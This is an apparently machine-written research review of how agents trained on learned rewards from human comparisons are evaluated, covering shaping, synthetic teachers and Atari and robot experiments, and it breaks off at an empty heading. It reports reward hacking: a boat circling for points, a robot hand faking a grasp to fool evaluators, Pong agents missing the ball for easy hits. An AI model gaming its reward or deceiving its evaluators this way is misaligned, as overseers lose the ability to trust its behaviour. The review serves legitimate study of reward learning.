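# Judging agents trained on a learned reward: benchmark score, fidelity of the reward, and what the teacher wanted

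## The goal, the benchmark reward, the learned reward and the policy

Reward learning trains an AI agent when nobody has specified what it should do in a form a computer can use. Software infers a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to the agent's behaviour, from a person's comparisons or demonstrations. The agent then learns to maximise the inferred reward. To test such a method, researchers often run it in a video game or robot simulator with a built-in scoring rule. They hide the rule during training and check the agent's score afterwards.

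A high benchmark score often means that the agent has succeeded. It is less clear what the score shows when the learned reward differs from the benchmark's coded reward, or when the coded reward differs from what the person giving feedback wanted.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action in the current state of its environment, which leads to a new state and a reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it.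 How fast the room warms or cools is part of the environment, and researchers call this part the dynamics.

The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. The best policy has the highest average return. Another policy's regret is how far its average return falls below that. If the best policy averages 100 and another averages 92, the second has a regret of 8. A regret figure is meaningful only if the reward function is specified, because the same policy can have no regret under one reward function and a great deal under another.

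### Learning a reward from comparisons

Writing a reward function by hand is hard for most tasks people care about. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The reward would have to be a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that maximises it but fails at the task. Their alternative was to ask a person, the teacher, which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In many experiments a program stands in for the person.

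The software records a policy, at first a poor one, acting in the environment. It picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each clip one to two seconds long, and shows them to the teacher. The teacher chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, and the software discards the pairs the teacher declines. Contractors hired as teachers took three to five seconds per comparison on average. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to each observation and action, and is fitted to agree with the teacher's answers so far. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those numbers. The changed policy produces new clips, and the process repeats.

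To fit numbers to choices, the procedure needs an assumption about how the two are related. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the learned reward summed over each clip. Then

P(teacher prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the current network gives clip 1 a total of 3 and clip 2 a total of 1. The difference of 2 gives a predicted chance of about 0.88 that the teacher picks clip 1. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for the teacher's actual answer, so it is 0.13 if the teacher picks clip 1 and 2.13 if the teacher picks clip 2. Fitting the reward means adjusting the network until the total penalty over all the comparisons is as small as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because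 people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This assumption lowers the predicted chance from 0.88 to 0.84.

Totals of 103 and 101 would have given the same 0.88. As Lambert points out, only differences in score matter, so the overall level of a learned reward is arbitrary.

The formula is a hypothesis about how people choose, and it is not especially secure. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, still use it for some of their experiments but warn that the assumption can be limiting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that differences in regret predict human choices better than differences in summed reward. For example, suppose a car collects no reward in either of two clips, but drives towards its destination in one and away from it in the other.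 The summed rewards are equal, but few people would judge the clips equally good. If the reward is fitted under a different rule from the one the teacher uses, collecting more answers may not correct the error.

ChatGPT later made learning from comparisons widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method is now one of several stages in training language models. The set-up there is simpler because the user's prompt is the state, the model's whole answer counts as a single action, and the reward model gives that answer one score.

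### Where the goal, the rewards and the behaviour can disagree

The intended objective is what the teacher wants the agent to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) counts the alignment problem as solved when the policy behaves as the user intends. The benchmark reward is the reward coded into the test environment. Papers usually call it the "true" or "ground-truth" reward, an unfortunate name because it need not match the intended objective. The benchmark return is the total benchmark reward that a policy collects. The learned reward is the function fitted to the teacher's feedback, and the policy is what someone finally deploys.

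The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a well-known example of a benchmark reward that conflicts with the intended goal. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the company included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the points would reflect racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could score highly without finishing the course. The problem was the coded score itself, since no reward had been learned from feedback. An agent that raced as intended could well have scored lower.

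The teacher's answers can also depart from what the teacher wants. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved of what they saw. A reward model could have fitted every one of their answers and still have been wrong about grasping. (The researchers dealt with this particular case by adding visual cues to the scene.)

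Finally, the policy can fall short of the learned reward because training failed. Leike and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that it separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so one can examine the reward model and the policy separately.

An experimenter who reports a good result may therefore be claiming that the policy scores well, that the learned reward is right, or that the teacher got what they wanted. Whether the policy scores well depends only on the policy and the benchmark reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) rescales returns so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and the best policy gets 1, and counts anything above 0.9 as near optimal. If random behaviour earned 20 and the best policy 120, a policy earning 112 would get 0.92. Claiming that the learned reward is right goes further, because a reward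 function also has implications for situations the trained policy never meets. Whether the teacher got what they wanted depends on the policy's behaviour and the intended objective, and may have no numerical measure.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that if a reward function generates the human's preferences, the agent ought to earn a high total reward under that function, so knowing the function allows a quantitative test. Where there is no such function, they proposed stating the goal in ordinary language and having a person judge how well the agent's behaviour meets it.

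The "if" condition holds by construction when the teacher is synthetic, meaning a program that answers comparison questions by consulting the benchmark reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues run part of their evaluation this way, on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. In such an experiment the benchmark reward takes the place of the intended objective, so there is no further question about what the teacher wanted, whereas with a human teacher that question remains.

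### When different numbers amount to the same reward

A learned reward can differ numerically from the benchmark reward and still rank policies the same way. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return and leaves the ranking unchanged. Certain extra rewards can also be added without harm. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns, and identified the kind of addition that is always safe.

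Klassen (2016), in lecture slides named after that paper, gives a small example. Four squares lie in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between squares earns −1, the step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. From the leftmost square the direct route returns 97, and each step back and forth lowers the return by 2. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, to speed up learning. A move right now earns 2 and a move left still earns −1, so going back and forth earns 1 each time, and the best policy is to do it forever. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

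The fix is to subtract 3 for every move left. To do this, we assign the squares the values −9, −6, −3 and 0 from left to right, assign the goal 0, and add the change in value from each move to its reward. The direct route now returns 106, and a step back and forth once again lowers the return by 2. Every route from the leftmost square to the goal gains exactly 9, so the routes keep their original ranking.

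These values are a potential, usually written Φ, and the method is potential shaping. Together with rescaling by a positive number λ it gives the general formula

R′(s, a, s′) = λ·R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. It works because, when one adds up the rewards along a route, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains, is the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. (In episodes that end, the final state must have potential zero.) Shaping moves reward earlier or later in time and leaves the best policies alone.

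Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two reward functions equivalent when this formula turns one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies for every starting point and all dynamics, even when their values differ, so comparing raw values is a poor test of a learned reward. Their distance between rewards, EPIC, removes these harmless differences first. An added reward that does not fit the formula will change the best policies in at least one environment, and DeepMind (2020) puts the CoastRunners targets in this class.

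*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that a learned reward which has absorbed some shaping may fail if the environment's dynamics change. In the row of squares, proper shaping depends on where the agent ends up, but a learned reward that takes in only the state and the action might represent it as a flat bonus of 3 for choosing "right". If "right" then stops working and leaves the agent where it was, proper shaping adds nothing, while the learned reward still adds 3 for every attempt.

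*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a teacher's comparisons can reveal about the reward, given unlimited data. If the teacher compares clips of every possible length and makes errors in exactly the Bradley-Terry pattern, the answers determine the reward everywhere except on transitions that cannot happen. If the teacher compares only whole episodes, some potential shaping remains undetermined, as do the rewards for states the agent can never reach. A teacher who never errs reveals less, because error rates carry information about how much better one clip is than another, while flawless answers give only the order. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use, which may stop being true if the environment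 changes.

### A perfect score from a wrong reward

Gleave and colleagues give an example with three outcomes. A user prefers A to B and B to C, and the agent learns to rank them A, C, B. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | User's values | Equivalent learned reward | Wrong learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The third column is the user's values doubled, with 5 added. In a one-step choice like this, shaping can only add the same amount to every outcome, so the column is equivalent to the user's reward. Its values differ from the user's by a total of 31 over the three outcomes. The last column differs by a total of only 12, but no rescaling or shaping will put its B and C in the right order. This error could arise innocently if the teacher only compares A with B and A with C, and picks A each time.

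A policy trained on the wrong reward goes to A. Its return by the user's values is 10, the maximum, so its regret is zero. Repeating the test in this environment will not reveal the error in the reward, because the policy is optimal there. If A becomes unavailable, the best policy under the learned reward goes to C, which is worth 0 to the user, even though B is available and worth 6. Training the policy further on the learned reward would not help, because it is already optimal under that reward.

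Gleave and colleagues call this case, in which the score is good but the reward is wrong, a false positive of judging a reward by the behaviour it produces. In a false negative, the reward is right but the training fails. Suppose the agent learns the reward in the third column, but A lies at the end of a long route that it rarely tries, and it settles for B. It earns 6 by the user's values, a regret of 4, and an experimenter looking only at the score would wrongly blame the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also criticises judging a reward model through a trained policy, because the result depends on the algorithm, the network design and the computing budget as well, and it is unclear which of these matter most. When human approval is both the training signal and the test, the two will also tend to fail in the same cases.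 An evaluator whom the robot hand fooled during training would probably approve of it again in the test.

Whether the A, B, C agent has failed depends on the claim being made about it. The claim that its policy does well where A is available is true, and someone who plans to deploy the policy there and discard the reward has little to worry about. Gleave and colleagues, who wrote "We learn rewards, not policies" in their conference slides, were concerned with the reward itself.

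Evaluations can mislead even when the environment stays the same. *CriticHack* (2026) examined reward models that score robots from camera images. It found, in simulation and on a physical robot, that two common checks can pass while the robot acts on the wrong object more and more often. The checks are whether the model scores successes higher than failures and whether the robot's success rate rises during training. Most of an untrained policy's failures make little progress and score low. Handling the wrong object looks like progress and scores higher than the attempts it is compared with, so training replaces low-scoring failures partly with successes and partly with attempts that handle the wrong object.

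## Experiments that hide the benchmark score from the agent

Experimenters usually test a reward-learning method by hiding the benchmark reward from the agent, training it on a teacher's comparisons, and then measuring its benchmark return. They normally also train another agent directly on the benchmark reward for comparison.

Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 experiments set the pattern, accepted this score as a test only where "the human's preferences are generated by a reward function r". By their definition, the human must always prefer the clip with the larger total reward under r. If someone often prefers the clip with the smaller total, a high score under r may not mean that the agent is doing what that person wants.

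### The robot tasks and the Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each task and game, they compared agents trained on comparisons by people, on comparisons by a synthetic teacher, and on the benchmark reward itself.

Christiano and colleagues first edited the robot rewards. The standard versions penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), which someone watching a clip cannot see, so they dropped the penalty. They also told the contractors who served as teachers what to look for. For the Swimmer robot, they said its centre should move to the right as fast as possible. Both steps brought the teachers' preferences and the benchmark reward closer together. That is reasonable in a test of the algorithm, but it makes the experiment poor evidence of how often coded rewards match what people want.

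With 700 human comparisons per task, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the benchmark reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic answers to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the benchmark reward, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. They also considered other explanations, such as a change in the relative scale of the rewards. The human results come from one run per task while the others average five, so small differences between them mean little.

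The Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents with a synthetic teacher matched or came close to agents trained on the score after 3,300 answers. In Seaquest and Qbert they approached that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never reached it. Agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse. With a human teacher, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

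### Where human feedback did better

In two tasks human teachers beat the alternatives, and in both their answers departed from the benchmark reward.

The Ant is a four-legged robot that should move to the right. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first and used speed only to break ties. The agent the contractors taught scored well above agents with a synthetic teacher. The benchmark reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found this hand-written bonus less useful than the contractors' feedback.

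In Enduro, a driving game, the aim is to pass other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely passes any, so it has little to learn from. Suppose neither of two clips shows a pass, but in one of them the agent is closing on the car ahead. A synthetic teacher that sees no points in either clip calls them equal. The human teachers tended to reward any progress towards passing, and their agent outscored one trained on the game's own score. (Researchers using a different algorithm, DQN, had achieved comparable results from the score alone, so the advantage was over an algorithm that explores this game badly.)

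Neither set of teachers fits the strict definition. A fallen Ant that slides quickly to the right may collect more benchmark reward than an upright one that barely moves, but under the instructions teachers should still prefer the upright one. The learned reward was therefore an inaccurate copy of the benchmark reward, and this inaccuracy raised the benchmark return.

Christiano and colleagues call this reward shaping, but we cannot tell from the scores whether it was potential shaping, the harmless kind. If it was not, a large enough reward for being close behind another car could make it best to stay there and never pass. That evidently did not happen during the Enduro agent's training, but we do not know whether the learned reward would still favour passing after much longer training.

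Later experiments have also found that policies trained on a learned reward can outperform policies trained on the reward it imitates. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies on four tasks from Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. On opening a door, policies trained on synthetic comparisons succeeded 90% of the time, against 79% for policies trained on the benchmark reward that had produced those comparisons. They also did better on one other task and worse on two. Meta-World has a detailed reward for partial progress and a separate test of whether the arm succeeded. The synthetic comparisons are based on the detailed reward, but the experimenters grade policies by the success test, so the detailed reward may be an imperfect guide to the grade.

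*SENIOR* (2025), which also uses Meta-World, treats training on the environment's reward as the upper limit on performance. Given results like these, such training is better treated as a reference point than as a limit.

### What a synthetic teacher settles in advance

The simplest synthetic teacher adds up the benchmark reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. *SENIOR* uses one because it answers immediately, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses one for "controlled evaluation and reproducibility".

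A synthetic teacher also makes failures easier to diagnose. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, and used a synthetic teacher in most of their experiments. They point out that when an agent trained this way scores badly, either the reward model has failed to fit the teacher's answers or the agent has failed to maximise the learned reward. With a human teacher, the person may also have given wrong answers, or may have a different idea of good play from the game's. Human teachers produced better results than the synthetic teacher only in Beamrider. Their results were similar in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because people and the score disagreed.

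A teacher that always picks the larger total benchmark reward fits Christiano and colleagues' definition exactly, so that reward serves as the intended objective, even though it can be an odd one. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives Meta-World's "true reward" for pressing a button as a term for how close the robot's hand is to the button multiplied by a term for how far the button has gone in, whereas a person teaching the task presumably just wants the button pressed.

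The experiment also cannot reveal a fault in the benchmark reward. In CoastRunners, a boat race game, points come from hitting targets. A synthetic teacher comparing a clip of a boat circling in the lagoon with one of a boat heading for the finish would prefer whichever earned more points. The learned reward would come to favour circling, and a policy trained on it would circle and get an excellent benchmark score. The experimenters could correctly report that their method had recovered the reward, even though the policy would fail to do what someone who wanted a race had intended.

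### Simulated mistakes and real people

A teacher that never errs is unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (2021) includes imperfect ones. The benchmark has two walking tasks, two Meta-World tasks and six synthetic teachers. Oracle always picks the clip with the larger total reward. Stoc picks that clip with a probability that depends on the difference between the totals, so it errs mostly when they are close. Mistake gives the wrong answer at random a fixed share of the time. Skip gives no answer when both clips are poor, Equal calls a tie when the totals are close, and Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip.

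Stoc and Myopic come from the Bradley-Terry formula with two constants added:

P(teacher prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(S₁ − S₂)))

Here S is the clip's total benchmark reward, weighted so that each step counts γ times as much as the next. The constant β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and as β grows its answers approach the Oracle's. Suppose a myopic teacher with γ = 0.5 compares two clips of two steps each. The first clip earns 3 and then 0, and the second earns 0 and then 2. The first has the larger unweighted total, but its weighted total is 1.5 and the second's is 2, so the teacher is more likely to prefer the second.

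*B-Pref* divides each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the benchmark reward, and uses success rates for the robot arm. The two algorithms it tests did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc. On a four-legged walking task, results were better with Skip and Equal than with Oracle. A method that works with a perfect teacher can therefore do badly with some imperfect ones, which is useful to know before paying for human answers.

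All six simulated teachers in *B-Pref* base their answers on the benchmark reward. The final grade uses the same reward on the walking tasks and Meta-World's own test of success on the robot-arm tasks. A simulated mistake misreports a goal that the experimenter has already fixed. *B-Pref* therefore measures how well a method recovers that goal from poor answers, and does not represent a teacher who wants something different.

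The simulated errors may also be of the wrong kind. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes teachers whose errors depend on features of the behaviour, such as how similar the two clips are, but leaves to future user studies the question of how often non-experts err in these ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* accepts that people seem to judge clips by regret more than by summed reward, but regret was too computationally demanding to calculate in its tasks, so its synthetic teacher compares whole trajectories instead. For complete episodes from the same starting point, a higher return means lower regret, so the two rules agree. However, an answer about a whole trajectory gives less information about which steps were good.

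In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues want synthetic feedback to remain a core part of evaluation because it allows many cheap and fair comparisons between methods, but they call it "not sufficient on its own". Real people get tired and distracted, misunderstand the task, and sometimes click the same option repeatedly to get through the work. They also answer at uneven speeds. In the 2017 experiments, progress on the Hopper robot was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the usual schedule.

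Some of these problems are errors that a better simulation could include. Disagreement about the goal is harder to simulate, because a synthetic teacher uses one coded reward in place of many people's judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model study in which the researchers and their hired labellers agreed on only 38% of answers in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. On a small subset, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time.

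It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues, for instance, know of no study that has measured the effect of fatigue on reward learning. Human answers also sometimes work better than synthetic ones. Luu and colleagues used human comparisons for a hopping-robot dataset because synthetic ones remained ineffective even in large quantities.

### How recent papers grade their agents

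Researchers still usually grade agents by the hidden score. *LEMUR* (2026) describes both scripted teachers and evaluation on the ground-truth reward as standard practice. *PAWS* (2026) reports success rates on Meta-World and episode returns on locomotion tasks, and *OPRIDE* (2026) compares methods by how well the resulting policies perform on a similar mix of tasks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses *B-Pref*'s teachers, adapted to a setting where users judge one clip at a time.

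Some work reports more than a single score. *LEMUR* gives its synthetic teachers conflicting goals, such as running fast and saving energy, and reports a return for each. It also directly compares the learned rewards with the benchmark rewards. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures order everything identically, was 0.95 for a hopping robot, 0.71 for a running one and 0.52 for a robot arm. The returns alone would not have shown that the arm's learned reward was so much less faithful.

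Human teachers mostly appear in small supplementary experiments. In *LEMUR*, the researchers acted as the teachers, and each answered 200 comparisons in under half an hour. *Residual Reward Models* sets aside one of its five Meta-World tasks for a human study. Luu and colleagues trained a physical robot arm on 5 to 10 human comparisons per task, then counted successes over ten attempts. The arm lifted a banana eight times with their method, and five times with the same training minus their additional machine-generated comparisons. Ten attempts is a small sample, but success was judged by whether the arm lifted the banana rather than by a total computed from a formula.

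*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) departs from the usual design by adding a learned human reward to the environment's reward. It judges the policies by task performance and safety. Combining the rewards makes sense when the experimenters already regard the environment's reward as incomplete.

### Help from the score display and the end of the episode

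A high score is evidence of reward learning only if the agent could not have earned it by other means. Atari games show the score on the screen. A reward model that receives the screen image as input could learn to rely on the displayed score, and would then be useless for any task without one. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black patch in all seven games. They also covered the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

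In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed that a reward model can rely on the displayed score. They trained reward models to predict the games' rewards, left the score visible, and then blurred parts of the screen to see which parts affected the output. The score display mattered most in Seaquest, while the ball mattered most in Breakout. This is because Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward, so the model only has to detect that some pixels have changed. Breakout updates its display one step too late to help.

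When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Seaquest reward model's output became much noisier. The return of a policy trained on it fell from 712 to 540. But the return of a policy trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the gap between the two narrowed even though the reward model was noisier. The shortcut had clearly affected the learned reward, but this was hard to see from the returns. They recommend removing the display from any such test.

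The end of an episode can also reveal the task to the agent. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the learned reward. This is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it matters a great deal if the agent's behaviour can end the episode. Suppose an episode ends when a robot falls over, and the learned reward is a constant +1 per step. Falling after 50 steps gives a total reward of 50, and staying up for 1,000 steps gives 1,000. The agent learns to stay up, and may get a respectable benchmark score from a reward that contains no information about the task. With a constant of −1, it would learn to fall over immediately.

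Christiano and colleagues noticed that such endings "encode information about the task" and removed them. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn from the teacher. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or a game had ended.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests, includes two tasks that test for this problem. In both, the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes does well in one and badly in the other.

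*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that the sign of the reward can bias agents that learn from demonstrations. Agents given only positive rewards failed every task and let each episode run to its time limit. Agents given only negative rewards did well when finishing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a task where episodes could end in other ways, their episodes were short, but they succeeded less often than agents given rewards of mixed sign. Testing only the first kind of task would have overstated how well the negative rewards worked.

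### Data that already contain the behaviour

In many recent experiments, the policy learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the environment. If the recordings show competent behaviour, copying them may be enough for a good score.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this on D4RL, a popular collection of such recordings, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced every reward in the data with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual. The table gives some of the resulting benchmark returns.

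| Task and data | Benchmark reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

For the two robots, training on an uninformative reward worked about as well as training on the real one. When the reward is always zero, the training algorithm Shin and colleagues used imitates the data. The maze recordings show an agent travelling between random places, so imitating them does not lead to the goal, and the reward matters. Shin and colleagues ran their main tests only on tasks where uninformative rewards made performance substantially worse.

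*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids D4RL for this reason and uses Meta-World. Luu and colleagues still include D4RL's Hopper and Walker recordings. Their results suggest the problem is less severe with their training algorithm, because poor learned rewards did lower the score. On one Hopper dataset, training on the benchmark reward scored 87.5, their method scored 91.1, and a simpler method limited to the ten labelled comparisons scored 36.5. Training the same algorithm on a constant reward would show how much of the 91.1 came from the recordings.

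## Experiments in which the human teacher and the benchmark disagree

Christiano and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for teachers of the driving game Enduro. Under the first, teachers were to favour passing as many cars as possible. Under the second, for what the researchers called "even mode", teachers were to favour a car that neither passes others nor lets them pass. A teacher following the even-mode instructions should prefer a clip in which the car stays beside its neighbour to one in which it overtakes three cars, but the overtaking clip gets the higher game score.

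The researchers acted as the teachers and trained an agent on the even-mode goal. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of the episode, although changes in the background confused it. A later reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's work also trained an agent to do this from human answers.

A car that stays level with other cars passes none of them, so its Enduro score should be about as low as that of an agent that has learned nothing. If it became worse at its task and began to drift past other cars, its score would go up, so the score is the wrong measure for this agent. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that the ultimate purpose of such a system is to let people specify a goal that is not present in the environment.

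The teachers in the ordinary Enduro experiment also departed from the score, because they rewarded any progress towards passing. But they did this to get the car to pass, so the score was still a fair test of the result. The two kinds of teacher can be hard to distinguish by their answers. While the agent trails behind the other cars, both will probably prefer the clip in which it catches up. They start to disagree only when it can draw level, because one of them then wants it to go on and pass.

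### Four causes of a bad score

Ibarz and colleagues, whose Atari agents learned from an expert's demonstrations as well as from comparisons, warn that the game score "may or may not align" with the reward the agent is trained on. With any teacher, a bad score can come from a poorly fitted reward model or a poorly trained agent, and a human teacher may also make mistakes or have a different goal. To tell these four causes apart, they trained some reward models on synthetic answers and others on human answers, and attributed the difference between them to mistakes and different goals. They also tested how much harm mistakes alone could do by having the synthetic teacher give a certain share of wrong answers.

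Ibarz and colleagues checked the learned rewards with scatter plots. After a successful training run, they froze the policy and the reward model, and added up both the game's reward and the learned reward over stretches of play. Some stretches lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, the length of the clips the teachers saw, and others lasted 1,000 steps, or a little over a minute. Each stretch gives one point on the plot. If the learned reward is a rescaled version of the game's reward, perhaps with a constant added, the points lie on a straight line. With synthetic answers, the points for most games were reasonably close to a line, especially over the longer stretches. They concluded that poor fit was not the main problem in those games.

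Comparing the learned reward with the score over both 25 and 1,000 steps helps to identify errors in timing. For example, a game might award 10 points when a shot hits its target, while the learned reward gives the credit two seconds earlier, when the agent takes aim. If the comparison uses 25-step stretches, the learned reward and the points will fall in different stretches. With 1,000-step stretches, they will usually fall in the same one, and the totals will agree. An error in timing like this may be harmless, although Ibarz and colleagues found that new agents trained on a frozen reward model could sometimes exploit it.

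The plots only cover situations that the trained policy reached. The comparison also somewhat favours the synthetic teacher, because its results come from the best of several runs, while there was only one human run.

Ibarz and colleagues had no separate test for whether the agent had failed to maximise the learned reward, and Seaquest shows how hard that cause can be to isolate. In this game a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. Agents trained on synthetic answers scored about 500, while the same algorithm trained on the game's score reached 12,400, although the synthetic answers covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The agents trained on synthetic answers never learned to surface. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and put a small penalty in its place, and the extra time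 for shooting was worth more than the penalty. The answers also failed to convey how many more points the game awards for bringing all the divers up than for shooting, because a teacher who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 points to 10. The teacher made no mistakes and had no other goal, but the agent still did badly, in large part because of the experiment's design.

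### Punishing deaths and rewarding hits

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer searches underground rooms full of traps, and points are rare. The human teacher punished deaths, although deaths don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. The reward model trained on human answers did not align with the game's reward, while the one trained on synthetic answers did.

A penalty for dying can stop an unskilled agent from practising even if it would hardly affect a skilled one. As an invented example, suppose the learned reward gives 100 for a treasure and subtracts 20 for each death, and an unskilled agent gets the treasure in one attempt out of ten and dies in the other nine. An attempt then earns 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 on average, so the agent does better by standing still. A skilled agent that succeeds nine times out of ten earns an average of 88 per attempt.

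Mistakes also played a part. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their experiments with human teachers. Errors at that rate from synthetic teachers did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. That game is probably so sensitive because it has so few points that most pairs of clips are ties and only a few answers carry information.

I would not lean too heavily on the split between mistakes and different goals, though.

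Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they distinguished mistakes from deliberate disagreements with the score. Their simulated mistakes were random, but human mistakes may follow a pattern. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, errors that depend on what the clips show are much harder to detect and filter out than uniformly random ones, and lead to poor performance. The noise test may therefore understate the damage that human mistakes did.

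Ibarz and colleagues describe the teacher as trying to shape the reward, which implies that the teacher wanted the treasure too, not an explorer who does nothing rather than risk death. In that case the score was a reasonable measure, because the agent failed by the teacher's standard as well as the game's. It failed because of how the teacher taught it, and the instructions may have contributed. Christiano and colleagues had told their Atari teachers that a clip showing a death is "definitely bad", and Ibarz and colleagues modelled their own instructions on that earlier study. If they kept this rule, a contractor could have punished deaths just by following the instructions.

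In Pong and Breakout, the human teachers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. As a result, the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Hardly anyone who wants a good Pong player wants this, so the low score fairly reflected the quality of the teaching. The teachers may have focused on hits because a clip of under two seconds often shows a hit but seldom a point. The 2017 guide for Breakout also lists hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking the blocks, but the guide for Pong mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and not letting it past your own paddle.

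Pong offers some further evidence that the teachers did not have a different goal. A small number of synthetic answers was enough to solve the game, whereas with a human teacher the score improved significantly as the number of answers grew. If the teacher had firmly wanted something other than points, the agent should have learned that other goal more accurately from more answers, and the score would have had no reason to rise. This is weak evidence, because there was only one human run for each number of answers. The Breakout result is even weaker evidence, because scores in that game vary a lot from run to run, depending on whether the agent discovers how to tunnel behind the wall of blocks.

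### Imprecise rewards that did no harm

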